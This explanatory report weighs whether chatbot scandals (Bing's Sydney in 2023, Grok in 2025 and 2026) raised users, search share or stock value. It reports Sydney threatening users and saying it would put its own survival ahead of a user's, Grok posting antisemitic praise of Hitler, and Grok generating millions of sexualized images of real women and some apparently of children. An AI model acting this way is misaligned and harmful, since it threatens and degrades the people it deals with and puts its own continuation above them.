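Microsoft had already offered an explanation in its review of the preview's first week, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could lose track of what it was answering or copy the questioner's tone. On February 17, in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns (one question and one reply each) and each user to 50 turns a day. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

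Many users were furious, and some said that Microsoft had "lobotomized" Sydney. The company began to relax the limits within days. Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge* reported that many people wanted longer chats back and announced new limits of six turns per session and 60 per day. The limits later rose to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*, and to 20 and 200 by the end of March, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

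The Bing team wrote in the same post that internal testing wouldn't typically uncover such long and intricate conversations. But Microsoft had received at least two warnings. A user had complained about a hostile "Sidney" on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, during earlier public tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also urged Microsoft to move more slowly, because the chatbot relied on an unreleased version of GPT-4 that needed more training and might produce inaccurate or bizarre answers. Microsoft declined to comment, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI's Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

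Techzine adds that Microsoft employees doubted the warning because ChatGPT was already public. That was a weak reason, because ChatGPT ran on a different model at the time. If the *Journal*'s report is right, Microsoft accepted a risk it had been told about, but that doesn't mean it hoped the warning would prove correct.

### The argument that it helped

During the scandal, the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz made the best case that Sydney was good for business, in TheWrap's *The Wacky, Unhinged Bing Chatbot Is Still Good for Microsoft's Business*. Apptopia estimated that daily downloads of the Bing app rose from a little more than 10,000 before the launch to more than 267,000 on the Saturday after it, a record for Bing and close to the Google app's 305,000. Searches for Bing were rising too. Kantrowitz called the screenshots "great marketing" and expected them to add to the surge,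 as long as the chatbot's behavior stayed "within reasonable bounds".

Kantrowitz gave several reasons why the bad behavior would do little damage. Bing had so small a share of the search market that people expected little of it, whereas Google had a reputation to protect and had just been hurt badly by one wrong answer from its chatbot, Bard. Microsoft's business customers didn't seem to care. One marketing executive who used the company's data software told Kantrowitz that he just wanted it to work, and it did. An analyst at RBC Capital Markets thought Microsoft's reputation had probably improved, because people were now discussing whether it had overtaken Google in AI. A Microsoft employee said it was a win that anyone was writing about Bing at all.

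Kantrowitz cited von Hagen as someone the misbehavior hadn't driven away. The chatbot had told von Hagen that it would probably put its own survival ahead of his, but von Hagen, a self-described "Google person", was now using it a lot every day. He was hardly a typical customer, though, since he had become part of the story by probing the system for its secrets.

Bicheno reached a similar conclusion a few days later. Unlike Kantrowitz, he also raised the possibility that Microsoft had released Sydney as a publicity stunt, but his only evidence was how well such a stunt would have worked.

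Kantrowitz also cited Microsoft's report that 71% of users had given Bing's AI answers a thumbs up, and inferred that errors and insults were probably a minority of interactions. That may be true, but the figure is poor evidence for it. Microsoft reported it for the "AI-powered answers" and discussed the chat feature separately, without an approval score, so someone could easily have liked the search summaries without ever having a long conversation with Sydney. The ratings also came from people who had wanted the new Bing enough to sign up early.

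### The downloads came first

The record Saturday was February 11, four days after the launch but three days before Pringle's article and five days before Roose's. Some users had already run into odd behavior, and the technology press had covered the leaked instructions, but Sydney's threats and declarations of love weren't yet a worldwide story. The scandal therefore can't have caused most of the jump from 10,000 downloads to 267,000. Kantrowitz described a surge that was already under way and only predicted that the screenshots would strengthen it, but readers who see the download figures next to the screenshots could easily assume that the screenshots caused the surge.

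The waitlist better explains the record downloads. Microsoft encouraged people on the list to install the Bing app to get access sooner, so many downloaded it to move up the queue. A person could install the app that Saturday and still be unable to chat with Bing.

ChatGPT is an even bigger confound. OpenAI released it at the end of November 2022, and it passed 100 million users within about two months. Anyone who had enjoyed ChatGPT, or heard about it from a friend, had a reason to try Bing, which offered what Nadella called "the next-generation model" for free, attached to a search engine. Many people would very probably have tried Bing at launch even if its chatbot had behaved well.

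The published numbers are too coarse to show whether the scandal kept downloads high after February 14. The estimates all show a large jump at the launch, but they differ on the peak. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* puts it at 150,000 installs a day, with 750,000 in total during the early period.

By May, interest in the Bing app had partly worn off, but it was still higher than before the launch. Microsoft (2023) reported that daily installs had quadrupled since launch. The company didn't specify the baseline, but if it was the old rate of about 10,000 a day, the new rate was about 40,000, less than a sixth of Apptopia's figure for the record Saturday.

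### A hundred million users, most of them old ones

In March 2023 Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily active users for the first time. It mostly credited "a number of years of steady progress", with "a little bit of a boost" from the more than a million people using the preview. It also said that about a third of them were new to Bing.

Some of the press, including TechSpot, took this to mean that a third of Bing's 100 million daily users were new, which would have meant 33 million new people in a month. The correct number is far smaller, because the third covered only the preview's active users, whom Microsoft numbered only as "millions". If there were 3 million of them (a guess for illustration), a third would be 1 million people, or 1% of Bing's daily users.

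Microsoft named two things that were driving trial and use. One was the growth of its web browser, Edge, which has Bing built in and had been gaining users for seven quarters. The other was that the new AI model had improved ordinary search results. Microsoft didn't mention publicity, but that omission means little because a company is unlikely to credit a scandal in a blog post.

The Bing app's growth outlasted the scandal. *ChatGPT fails to gain market share for Microsoft's Bing*, a Bloomberg report in the Irish Examiner, tracks that growth using Sensor Tower's estimates. A month before the launch, people were spending 33% less time on Bing than a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2023, the app had 3.1 million monthly active users in the United States, more than double the number a year earlier, and by the end of the year it had 4.4 million. If a burst of curiosity about Sydney had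 been the main cause, the number should have peaked in the spring and then fallen. The steady climb fits better with a product that was improving and getting easier to use. Microsoft dropped the waitlist in May and added a better image generator in October.

### Bing's share of search

Bing makes its money from advertisements next to search results, so its share of the search market is the closest public measure of whether any of this was worth having. StatCounter, an analytics firm, estimates that share from the visits that search engines send to other websites. MPGOne's *Search Engine Market Share Statistics (2010 to 2026)* averages its monthly figures by year:

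| Year | Bing's share worldwide | Bing's share in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 3.20% | 6.91% |
| 2023 | 2.98% | 6.64% |
| 2024 | 3.75% | 7.38% |
| 2025 | 4.03% | 7.98% |
| 2026 (January to September) | 4.85% | 9.53% |

Bing's share of the search market was smaller in 2023, the year of Sydney, than in 2022. According to the e-commerce site Oberlo, its worldwide share fell from 3.59% in October 2022 to 2.81% in February 2023. In April, two months after Roose's article, it was 2.76%, the lowest for the period.

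These numbers don't rule out a benefit from Sydney. Bing's share had been falling before the launch, and it might have fallen further without the new chatbot and the attention it got. StatCounter's method also doesn't count someone who spent an evening arguing with Sydney and never clicked a link. That may be why Engadget could report an early 15% rise in Bing's traffic while its share stayed flat. But such conversations are worth little to a company that sells search advertisements.

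Bing's share recovered later in the year. From February 2023 to January 2024 it rose from 2.81% to 3.43% worldwide and from 6.35% to 7.87% in the United States, according to Search Engine Land's *One year later* (2024). Microsoft had once said that each percentage point of the search market could bring it $2 billion in extra revenue. At that rate, the worldwide gain of 0.62 points would be worth roughly $1.2 billion, and even a small part of that would be a large return on a few weeks of bad publicity. But it is hard to credit any of the gain to Sydney, because it came after April, when the scandal was over and Microsoft had opened the chatbot to everyone.

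Most of Bing's growth came even later. Its worldwide share reached 5.29% in September 2026, its highest month in StatCounter's data. Part of the recent rise may come from a change in the devices that StatCounter observes. Bing does much better on desktop computers than on phones, and desktops accounted for 45.9% of web traffic in the first nine months of 2026, up from 39.8% in 2025. But a change in devices can't explain Bing's gain in 2024, when the desktop share fell. Microsoft's long effort to build AI into Bing, Edge and Windows is a more likely cause of the growth than Sydney's messages to a columnist in 2023.

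Even this growth has hardly threatened Google, which still had about 90% of the market in September 2026. In a 2025 ruling on how to remedy Google's search monopoly, a US judge wrote that "No existing rival has wrested market share from Google", according to MLex.

### Bing had little to lose

Kantrowitz's point about low expectations can be put in terms of the awareness condition, under which a scandal raises sales only if the new customers outnumber the lost ones. Let $s$ be a product's share of the market and $d$ the fraction of its users whom a scandal drives away. To break even, the product has to win over a fraction $g$ of everyone else, where

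$$g = \frac{d\,s}{1-s}$$

The same misbehavior that was a small risk for Bing would have been a terrible one for Google. According to StatCounter, Bing had 2.81% of worldwide search in February 2023 and Google had 93.37%. If a scandal drove away a tenth of Bing's users, Bing could make up the loss by winning 0.29% of the people who used other search engines, or about one in 350. If Google lost a tenth of its users, it would have to win 141% of the people who used other search engines, which is impossible. These figures are only a rough guide because StatCounter measures visits, not people.

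Unlike a first-time novelist, Bing was already familiar enough for people to joke about. It had existed since 2009, but few people thought of it when they wanted to search for something. A scandal can remind them of Bing, but they have to remember it later, when they open a browser, and most people then use whatever search engine the browser already offers.

The only new thing the coverage told people was that Bing now had an unusually lifelike chatbot. This is probably where Sydney helped most. A dull chatbot with accurate footnotes wouldn't have reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and some readers probably concluded that Microsoft's technology was more advanced than they had thought. But the launch had already been worldwide news, so Sydney added awareness mainly among people who don't follow technology. Bing's break-even point was so low that even a small number of these people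 could have made the episode profitable, but Microsoft's published figures are too coarse to show a gain or loss of that size.

The episode seems to have done Microsoft little harm. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, had warned Kantrowitz that there would probably be "a big backlash" if Microsoft fully released the chatbot as it was. Microsoft changed it first, so his prediction was never properly tested. The episode did give people who wanted stricter rules for the industry an example to use. The computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation when he testified to the US Senate in July 2023. Any harm from that would have affected every AI company, including Microsoft's competitors.

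### Having a product when people arrive

People curious about Sydney could try the product, but not right away. Anyone who read Roose's article on February 16 and wanted to talk to Sydney had to join a waitlist. By the next day, even people who already had access could get only five replies at a time, whereas Roose had talked with it for two hours. Most people who came for the spectacle therefore missed it, because the limit was in place before Microsoft let them in. People who wanted a free AI model that could search the web also had to wait, but that product was still available.

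This second kind of demand seems to have been much larger, judging by the number of conversations. Users had held more than 45 million chats by Microsoft's March announcement, a little over a month after the launch, and more than half a billion by early May. If Microsoft counted chats the same way both times, the monthly rate after the first month was about five times the rate during it. Microsoft was admitting more people and loosening the limits over this period, so the growth doesn't show that a tamer chatbot was more popular, but it does show that use could grow quickly without Sydney's outbursts. Some of the new users may well have heard of the chatbot because of those outbursts, in which case Microsoft was still benefiting from them after it had stopped them.

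Microsoft could curb Sydney's worst behavior without withdrawing the product because it came mostly in very long conversations, which few people had. Limiting their length got rid of much of it and left search and short chats intact. Tay's fault was harder to isolate. Repeating what strangers told it and learning from them were nearly the whole experiment, so Microsoft could stop the abuse only by withdrawing Tay, which left curious people with nothing to try.

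Microsoft might have gained more users in February 2023 if it had let everyone in at once. Kantrowitz's article appeared when interest was near its height, and the waitlist lasted another eleven weeks, so Microsoft probably lost some curious people. But an open launch would also have put many more people into long conversations with a chatbot that threatened some of them, and Narayanan expected a backlash in that situation.

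## Did Grok gain users from its scandals, and did they stay?

Microsoft curbed Sydney within days, but xAI kept much of what made Grok notorious. The Grok app gained users during both of its worldwide scandals, in July 2025 and January 2026. The January scandal is the better test of whether misbehavior attracts customers, because in July xAI released a major new model the day after Grok's most notorious posts.

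### One week in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X posted a series of antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Late the next day xAI released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, along with SuperGrok Heavy, a $300-a-month subscription that cost ten times as much as the standard one. On July 14 it added animated companions, including Ani, an anime character designed to flirt with users. (Platformer's *Grok is on the rocks* (2025) blames the antisemitic posts on Grok 4, but xAI hadn't released it yet.)

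Appfigures' estimates for the iPhone app, as reported in BusinessGhana's *Grok's AI companions drove downloads* and ProPakistani's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike*, cover all three events:

| Day | What happened | Downloads | Gross revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Antisemitic posts | 52,000 | $99,000 |
| July 9 | Grok 4 and the $300 plan | not reported | not reported |
| July 11 | | 197,000 | $419,000 |
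| July 14 | Companions | about 122,000 | $310,000 |
| July 15 | | 171,000 | $337,000 |

(The reports give 52,000 downloads as the level before Grok 4, without naming the day. The July 14 download figure follows from the 40% rise they give for the next day.)

Grok's downloads nearly quadrupled and its revenue more than quadrupled in three days, but nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the posts and how much came from the launch of the new model. People heard about both on the same days and in the same countries, so there is no market where the effect of either can be measured separately.

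The rise in revenue suggests that the launch mattered more. Daily revenue rose by $320,000, the price of about 1,070 subscriptions to the $300 plan. Enthusiasts who wanted the best available model might well pay that much, but someone who installed Grok to see whether it would praise Hitler probably wouldn't.

The app had also climbed the charts after an earlier model release, without a scandal on this scale. Grok 3 made it the most popular app in Apple's US store within 24 hours in February 2025, according to Appfigures' *Grok Dethroned ChatGPT Last Week* (2025), and it stayed there for several days. After Grok 4, the app reached third place and soon slipped to 17th. The comparison is rough because the app was much newer in February, but it gives no sign that the antisemitic posts contributed to the app's rise after Grok 4.

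Grok's revenue also stayed high for longer than a scandal's publicity usually lasts. *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (Ariel, 2025) reports Appfigures data showing that Grok's net revenue, after app store fees, rose 161%, from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. Over the same months, revenue grew 55% at Gemini and 40% at Claude, and fell 8% at ChatGPT. Appfigures gave no separate figure for July, but *Grok's Mobile Revenue Rose 119% in Q3* (Ariel, 2025) puts the third-quarter total at $18.5 million. August was a record, so July can't have brought in more than $6.8 million, which leaves at least $4.9 million for September, nearly twice the June figure.

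Ariel credits the growth to new features and to Musk's constant promotion of them on X. The most important feature was Imagine, which generates images and video. Imagine is a much more plausible reason for people to have kept paying in September than a few days of antisemitic posts in July.

Grok's companions attracted people who were less willing to pay than those who came after Grok 4, at least at first. After Grok 4 launched, daily revenue rose by about $2.20 for each additional daily download. After the companions launched, it rose by about 55 cents. Only subscribers on the $30 plan could use Ani, one of the companions, so many people who downloaded the app to try it probably left without paying. These figures compare single days, though, and some of those people may have subscribed later.

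The scandal may even have slowed Grok down. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* treats the growth as having happened despite the posts, and Platformer thought a series of "comical, unforced errors" had blunted the app's momentum. Neither could estimate how Grok 4 would have sold without the posts, so the claim that it grew despite them is no better supported than the claim that it grew because of them.

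Moore and Zhao (2025) reported in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* that Grok's mobile use rose by nearly 40% in July. They work at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in xAI. Meta's AI app had grown much more slowly, especially after its users discovered in June that some of their posts were appearing on a public feed. That scandal exposed the product's own users, while Grok's posts mostly insulted other people. This fits the idea that customers punish a product more for harming them than for harming strangers, but two apps can't establish it, and the release of Grok 4 may explain some of the difference.

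### Millions of images in January 2026

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) describes how xAI merged its image-editing tools into X in December 2025, which let anyone with an account alter a picture. A user could tag Grok's account under someone else's photo and ask for a change, and Grok would post the result publicly. By the end of the month, large numbers of users were asking it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and some of the photos showed children. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted an admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted by Grok's account.

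Requests surged after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on December 31. Conger and colleagues counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before the post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after, about 14 times as many. On January 8, X let only paying users create images through the account. On January 14, it blocked the account from putting real people in revealing clothing, but Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still did so.

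The most widely quoted estimate of how many sexualized images Grok posted comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. An AI model and reviewers judged 12,995 of them, or 65%, to be sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. At that rate, Grok posted about 3 million sexualized images in that period, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children, based on 101 such images in the sample.

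With a sample of 20,000 images, the margin of sampling error for the larger number is less than one percentage point, or about 30,000 images. The margin for images of children is proportionally wider, with a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, because that estimate depends on 101 cases. Neither range accounts for classification errors.

The definition of "sexualized" matters far more. CCDH counted anyone in underwear, swimwear or a sexual pose, so its estimate includes some images of invented characters and of adults who asked Grok to alter their own photos, and it does not measure the number of victims. Conger and colleagues, who counted only images of women and described their method as conservative, put the share at 41%. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. All of these shares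 imply well over a million images in less than two weeks.

### How much Grok grew

Every firm that published an estimate for January found a large rise, although they measured different things over different periods:

| Firm | What it measured | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apptopia | Daily downloads | Late December to early January | About 500,000 to nearly 1 million |
| Sensor Tower | Average daily downloads worldwide | January 1–19 against the same days in December | +72% |
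| Similarweb | Monthly downloads | December to January | About 11 million to 16 million |
| Similarweb | Monthly app users | December to January | About 47 million to just over 60 million |
| Apptopia | Share of daily US chatbot-app users | December to January | 12.0% to 15.2% |

The Apptopia figures come from *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the Sensor Tower figure from Siddiqui and colleagues, and the Similarweb figures from Aigazine. The rise in downloads looks smaller over longer periods, falling from roughly 100% at the peak to 72% over 19 days and 43% over the month. A short spike would produce that pattern, but differences between the firms' methods could too.

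Judging by Similarweb's numbers, some people who had stopped using the app also seem to have returned. Suppose a fifth of December's 47 million users didn't open it in January. Even if all 16 million of January's downloads produced active users, the total would be only about 54 million, 6 million short of January's actual figure. Those 6 million would have to be people who already had Grok on their phones and started using it again. They may have returned because of either the publicity or a new feature.

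The shares Reuters reports for the same months, 14% and 17.8%, are higher, apparently because they leave out smaller chatbots, but Grok's share grew by 27% in both sets of figures. These are shares of daily users, and some people use more than one chatbot. *Gen AI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026) reports that about 20% of AI users have at least two such apps, so Grok could have gained users without ChatGPT losing any.

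A rising share is better evidence than rising downloads, because Christmas and new phones increase downloads for every chatbot. By Kantrowitz's figures, Grok's US share climbed from 1.6% in January 2025 to 12.0% in December, or just under one percentage point a month. Grok was already growing quickly, and Aigazine describes the following January as its fourth straight month of expansion, but its 3.2-point gain that month was about three times its average over the previous year.

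Nikita Bier, X's head of product, wrote on January 6 that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history. He didn't mention the images or define engagement. The United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, which would have sent many people to X even without the images. Record engagement also doesn't necessarily mean a record number of users. On January 7, X had 125 million daily users on phones, fewer than Meta's rival app Threads, according to Similarweb data in 9to5Mac's *Threads more popular than X on iPhone; Grok CSAM controversy intensifies*.

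### Why people came in January

New models explain less of this rise than of the one in July. Musk posted repeatedly about a new model as the criticism grew, but nothing on the scale of Grok 4 came out in the first weeks of January. The likelier causes are promotion inside X, curiosity about the scandal, and demand for the images.

The Emarketer analyst's explanation, promotion inside X, is plausible for the year as a whole but fits January less well, because X had been promoting Grok for months. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* gives another reason for doubt. Fewer than 1% of sessions on the X app led straight to a session on Grok, though that share had doubled since December. This measure would miss someone who saw Grok on X and installed it a day later. But the share of Grok's US users who also used X fell from 63% to 46% over three quarters, and the growing share who didn't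 use X must have heard of Grok elsewhere.

Some of the new users surely heard of Grok from the news. But curiosity was a weaker reason to install Grok than it was to try Sydney. People who wondered what talking to Sydney was like had to use Bing, whereas Grok's images were public and could be seen on X without installing the Grok app. Curiosity could therefore explain X's busy week better than it explains the app's downloads.

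People who wanted to make such images had a better reason to install the app, because it let them do so in private and, after January 8, without paying X. In February, Reuters reporters found that the chatbot still produced near-nude images of real people on request.

The total number of images also suggests that the public scandal was a small part of Grok's use. At a staff meeting in February, an xAI executive said that users had generated 6 billion images in the previous 30 days, six times as many as Google had recently reported for its own image tool. That is 200 million a day. At the height of the scandal, Grok's account had posted about 490,000 a day, or roughly 0.25% as many. Most of the 6 billion may have been harmless, and the executive had every reason to pick an impressive number, but there was evidently enormous demand for image generation that had little to do with watching a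 controversy on X.

The coverage probably raised conversion as well as awareness among people who wanted these images, because they learned from it that a mainstream app would do what most others refuse to do.

### The offending feature as the product

In June 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported estimates from two recent xAI employees that well over half of Grok's traffic came from pornographic images and videos, adult role-play or other sexual uses. The Information also observed that many of the most popular posts on forums for Grok users are pornographic (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Herald Business adds that even xAI's specialized coding model received a significant share of such requests, apparently because it cost less to use than the general model.

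These are two people's estimates, and "traffic" isn't the same as users. Suppose a fifth of Grok's users each make ten requests a day for adult content, and the rest each make two a day for other things. Adult content would then account for 56% of requests but only 20% of users. Video and role-play encourage repeated requests, so the real gap between adult content's share of requests and its share of users could be large. Still, even a fifth of users would be a major part of the business.

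The timing of the estimate matters more than its exact size. The employees were describing Grok around five months after the January outrage, when few newspapers were still writing about the images. If publicity had been the main attraction, sexual use should have faded with the coverage. There seems instead to be a lasting demand, and people who want this content can tell each other about Grok on forums without help from the press.

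The case that the permissive feature attracted users is therefore fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that the public outrage attracted people the feature alone would not have, because the two came within days of each other.

The timing of Grok's rise in the app charts is some evidence that the outrage attracted users. Grok reached the top of the charts in several regions in early January, just as the controversy was reaching a wider public and at most a few weeks after the feature became available on X. But during those weeks, users were also showing each other what the feature could do, with millions of public examples, so word of mouth would have produced much the same timing.

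Grok's mostly male audience is weak evidence that sexual content explains its growth, though commentators sometimes cite it as proof. Kantrowitz reports that 82% of Grok's weekly US users were male, compared with about half of ChatGPT's. But Claude's users were 77.8% male by the same estimates, and Claude has no reputation for pornography. The 82% figure also covers the six months up to February, so it mostly describes people who used Grok before the scandal.

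### By April the burst was over

Downloads of the Grok app fell from more than 20 million in January to about 8.3 million in April, according to estimates by the data firm AppMagic that the *Wall Street Journal* published and Social Media Today summarized. April's total was probably lower than before the scandal, since Similarweb estimated 11 million downloads in December, but the comparison is shaky because the two firms' January totals differ so much.

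A fall in downloads shows that fewer new people are arriving, but not whether earlier users left. Similarweb's counts of daily use are more relevant, and they fell too. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026) reports that the app averaged 13.9 million daily users in March and 12.2 million in April. Daily visits to Grok's website dropped from 10.5 million to 9.3 million. Grok ranked second to ChatGPT among chatbot apps by daily users in January, and fifth by April. It had fewer users than at the start of the year, but its app still had 83.5% more than in April 2025.

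Similarweb's user counts are less reliable than its trends. It estimated that Gemini's app had only 14.8 million daily users in April, while Alphabet reported 950 million monthly users in July, according to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). The difference between daily and monthly use doesn't explain a gap that large, so the two must be counting quite different things. But an error that stays constant from month to month wouldn't make Grok's count fall while Gemini's and Claude's rose.

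Like the rise, the decline has several possible explanations. People who came out of curiosity may have lost interest, as one would expect after a scandal. X had also put some of Grok's functions behind a paywall, partly to limit the abuse and partly to raise more revenue for xAI, and several senior xAI engineers had left. Meanwhile, Claude's app grew from 16 million to 23 million daily users in a single month. If the paywall was the main cause, many of January's users had come for free images and left when the images were no longer free. That would again make the feature more important than the publicity.

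Apptopia's data are the best evidence that many newcomers stayed for a while. Grok's churn in the United States, the share of users who stop using the app, fell from 45% in the second quarter of 2025 to 36% in the first quarter of 2026. If most of January's new users had left within a few weeks, churn should have risen that quarter. Worldwide, the app also averaged 56% more daily users that quarter than in the previous one.

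Churn of 36% is still high, and the figure mixes January's newcomers with people who had used Grok for a year. If the longtime users mostly stayed, churn among the newcomers could be much higher. The quarter also ended in March, so the figure misses the decline that Similarweb found in April. xAI hasn't published retention figures for January's newcomers alone.

The heaviest users became more attached. Among the top tenth by time spent, churn fell from 21% to about 15% over the same period, and average daily use rose from 58 minutes to nearly two hours. People who come to look at a scandal don't stay for two hours a day, but companions, role-play and video generation, all of which xAI added or expanded in those months, could easily hold someone's attention that long.

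### How 117 million users fits with a decline

SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing seems to contradict the fall in April. According to EconoTimes, the filing reported roughly 89 million monthly users of "Grok AI features" at the end of 2025 and 117 million on March 31, 2026, a 31% increase during the months of the scandal. Companies are legally liable for false statements in such filings, so the count is probably accurate for whatever it covers.

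The figures can all be true at once, because each describes a different kind of use:

| Measure | Who counts | Latest period | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppMagic downloads | People installing the app | April 2026 | Down nearly 60% since January |
| Similarweb daily app users | People opening the app on an average day | April 2026 | Down about 12% since March |
| Similarweb web visits | Visits to Grok's website, including repeat visits | April 2026 | Down about 11% since March |
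| SpaceX monthly users | Anyone using a Grok feature at least once in the month | March 2026 | Up 31% since December |

SpaceX's monthly total may include people who use Grok only inside X, so it can grow while daily use of the app shrinks. SpaceX's count also stops at the end of March, before the steepest falls that Similarweb reported, which came in April.

The share of X's users who use Grok is probably lower than the 21% that press accounts often give. Social Media Today and Chowdhry, in *SpaceX*, both get that figure by dividing Grok's 117 million users by X's 550 million monthly users. This assumes that everyone who uses Grok also uses X, but Apptopia's estimates suggest that more than half of the Grok app's American users don't.

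Few of Grok's 117 million users paid. Fortune (2026) puts the number of subscribers at 1.9 million, or 1.6%, and compares that with about 5% for ChatGPT in 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because X adds casual users to its total and ChatGPT has no social network that does the same. But 1.9 million is still a small number of subscribers for a product that had twice received worldwide publicity. Chowdhry reports that Grok and X subscriptions together brought in about $365 million in 2025, while Bloomberg has reported that xAI was spending up to $1 billion a month.

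### The rest of 2026

Grok didn't repeat its January surge. In its December review of the year, International Business Times judged that Grok had "stalled after a strong start", while ChatGPT added the most users and Claude grew fastest in percentage terms. An estimate for September, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), combined website visits and app sessions for six chatbots. ChatGPT had more than 81% of the total, and none of the others, including Grok, reached 10%. The estimate counts sessions rather than people, so it can't be compared directly with Grok's 15.2% of daily app users in January, but it doesn't suggest that the scandal made Grok a lasting rival to ChatGPT.

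xAI's most promising product in late 2026 has little to do with either scandal. Grok Bot, which the company (by then called SpaceXAI) launched in beta on August 11, is an agent with its own computer in the cloud. It can sign in to a customer's applications and do jobs such as researching sales leads. Osmonbekov's figure of 800,000 paid weekly users in November shows that people were willing to use it.

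Those 800,000 people didn't all choose to pay for Grok. Ten days after the launch, SpaceXAI began including Grok Bot in several plans for Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had acquired (*Grok Bot is now included with more plans*, 2026). In October the company, by then renamed SpaceXSI, combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium in a single subscription starting at $8 a month (*Introducing The X Subscription*, 2026). Someone who subscribes to write code or to see fewer ads on X now counts as a paying customer for all four, so subscriber numbers from late 2026 can't show how many customers Grok's notoriety attracted.

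Revenue is also weak evidence that Grok's behavior helped the company, because some of it comes from renting computers to Grok's competitors. SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter, but Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, attributes that growth to computing leases, Cursor, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google as well as to Grok.

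SpaceX most wants business customers, who are also the least likely to be attracted by a scandal. Its filing valued the potential market for AI software in businesses at $22.7 trillion, against $760 billion for consumer subscriptions. Both figures are the company's own, very optimistic estimates, but they show that it expects most of the money to come from businesses. An employer choosing an AI system for its staff has little to gain from one best known for undressing people, and would have a lot to explain if something went wrong. Data from the corporate card company Ramp, cited by Fortune, put xAI's adoption among businesses at just 3%, though businesses had other reasons to hesitate, including Grok 4's weakness at coding, which Platformer had noted in 2025.

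## How do share prices and company valuations respond to AI failures?

User figures cover only the first months after a scandal. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn for years to come, including the effects of customers it may lose later and fines it may have to pay. Listed companies' shares have tended to fall after AI failures, but usually by so little that the fall is hard to distinguish from chance. Alphabet, Google's parent company, twice lost close to $100 billion in market value after an AI embarrassment, though the embarrassment may not have caused all of either loss.

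### How an event study works

To work out how far a piece of news moved a share, researchers first choose an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading before the event. Méndez-Suárez, Simón-Moya and Muñoz-de Prat (2023), in *Do current regulations prevent unethical AI practices?*, used the period from 250 to 50 days before each event. Over that window, they estimate how the share normally moves with the market:

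$$R_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t} + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{m,t}$ is the market's return on the same day. $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share responds to the market, $\alpha_i$ is its average return when the market doesn't move, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is the variation left over. The abnormal return on a day near the event is the actual return minus the predicted one:

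$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t})$$

Adding up the abnormal returns over an event window of $L$ days gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. The last step is to ask whether the CAR is large compared with the share's ordinary ups and downs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the leftover variation in the estimation window, a simple test statistic is

$$t = \frac{CAR}{\sigma\sqrt{L}}$$

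A value beyond about 2 in either direction would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. Suppose a company's chatbot insults a head of state, and its share has an $\alpha$ of 0.02%, a $\beta$ of 1.2 and a $\sigma$ of 1.5%:

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of the news | −0.50% | −0.58% | −4.00% | −3.42% |
| One day later | +0.40% | +0.50% | +1.30% | +0.80% |
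| Two days later | −0.20% | −0.22% | −0.52% | −0.30% |
| Total | | | | −2.92% |

On the first day, $t$ is −2.3, which counts as statistically significant. Over all three days it is only −1.1, because the share price partly recovered and the longer window contains more ordinary variation. The choice of window can therefore change the result. Short windows miss leaks and slow reactions, and long ones include unrelated news. Méndez-Suárez and colleagues used five days on either side of each event and got similar results with other windows.

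The method also assumes that the news surprised investors. If they had expected it, the price would already have fallen, and the event study would show no drop even if the failure was expensive.

### The average AI failure

The most direct evidence comes from *Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024), which examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. The failures lowered the companies' market value on average, and small companies' shares fell more than large ones'. Accuracy failures did the most damage, followed by failures of safety, then privacy, then fairness.

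Company size matters partly because the same loss is a larger share of a smaller company's value. A failure that costs $50 million in future profits takes 5% off the value of a $1 billion company, but only 0.005% off a $1 trillion company. The effect of even a worldwide scandal can therefore be too small to detect in a technology giant's share price.

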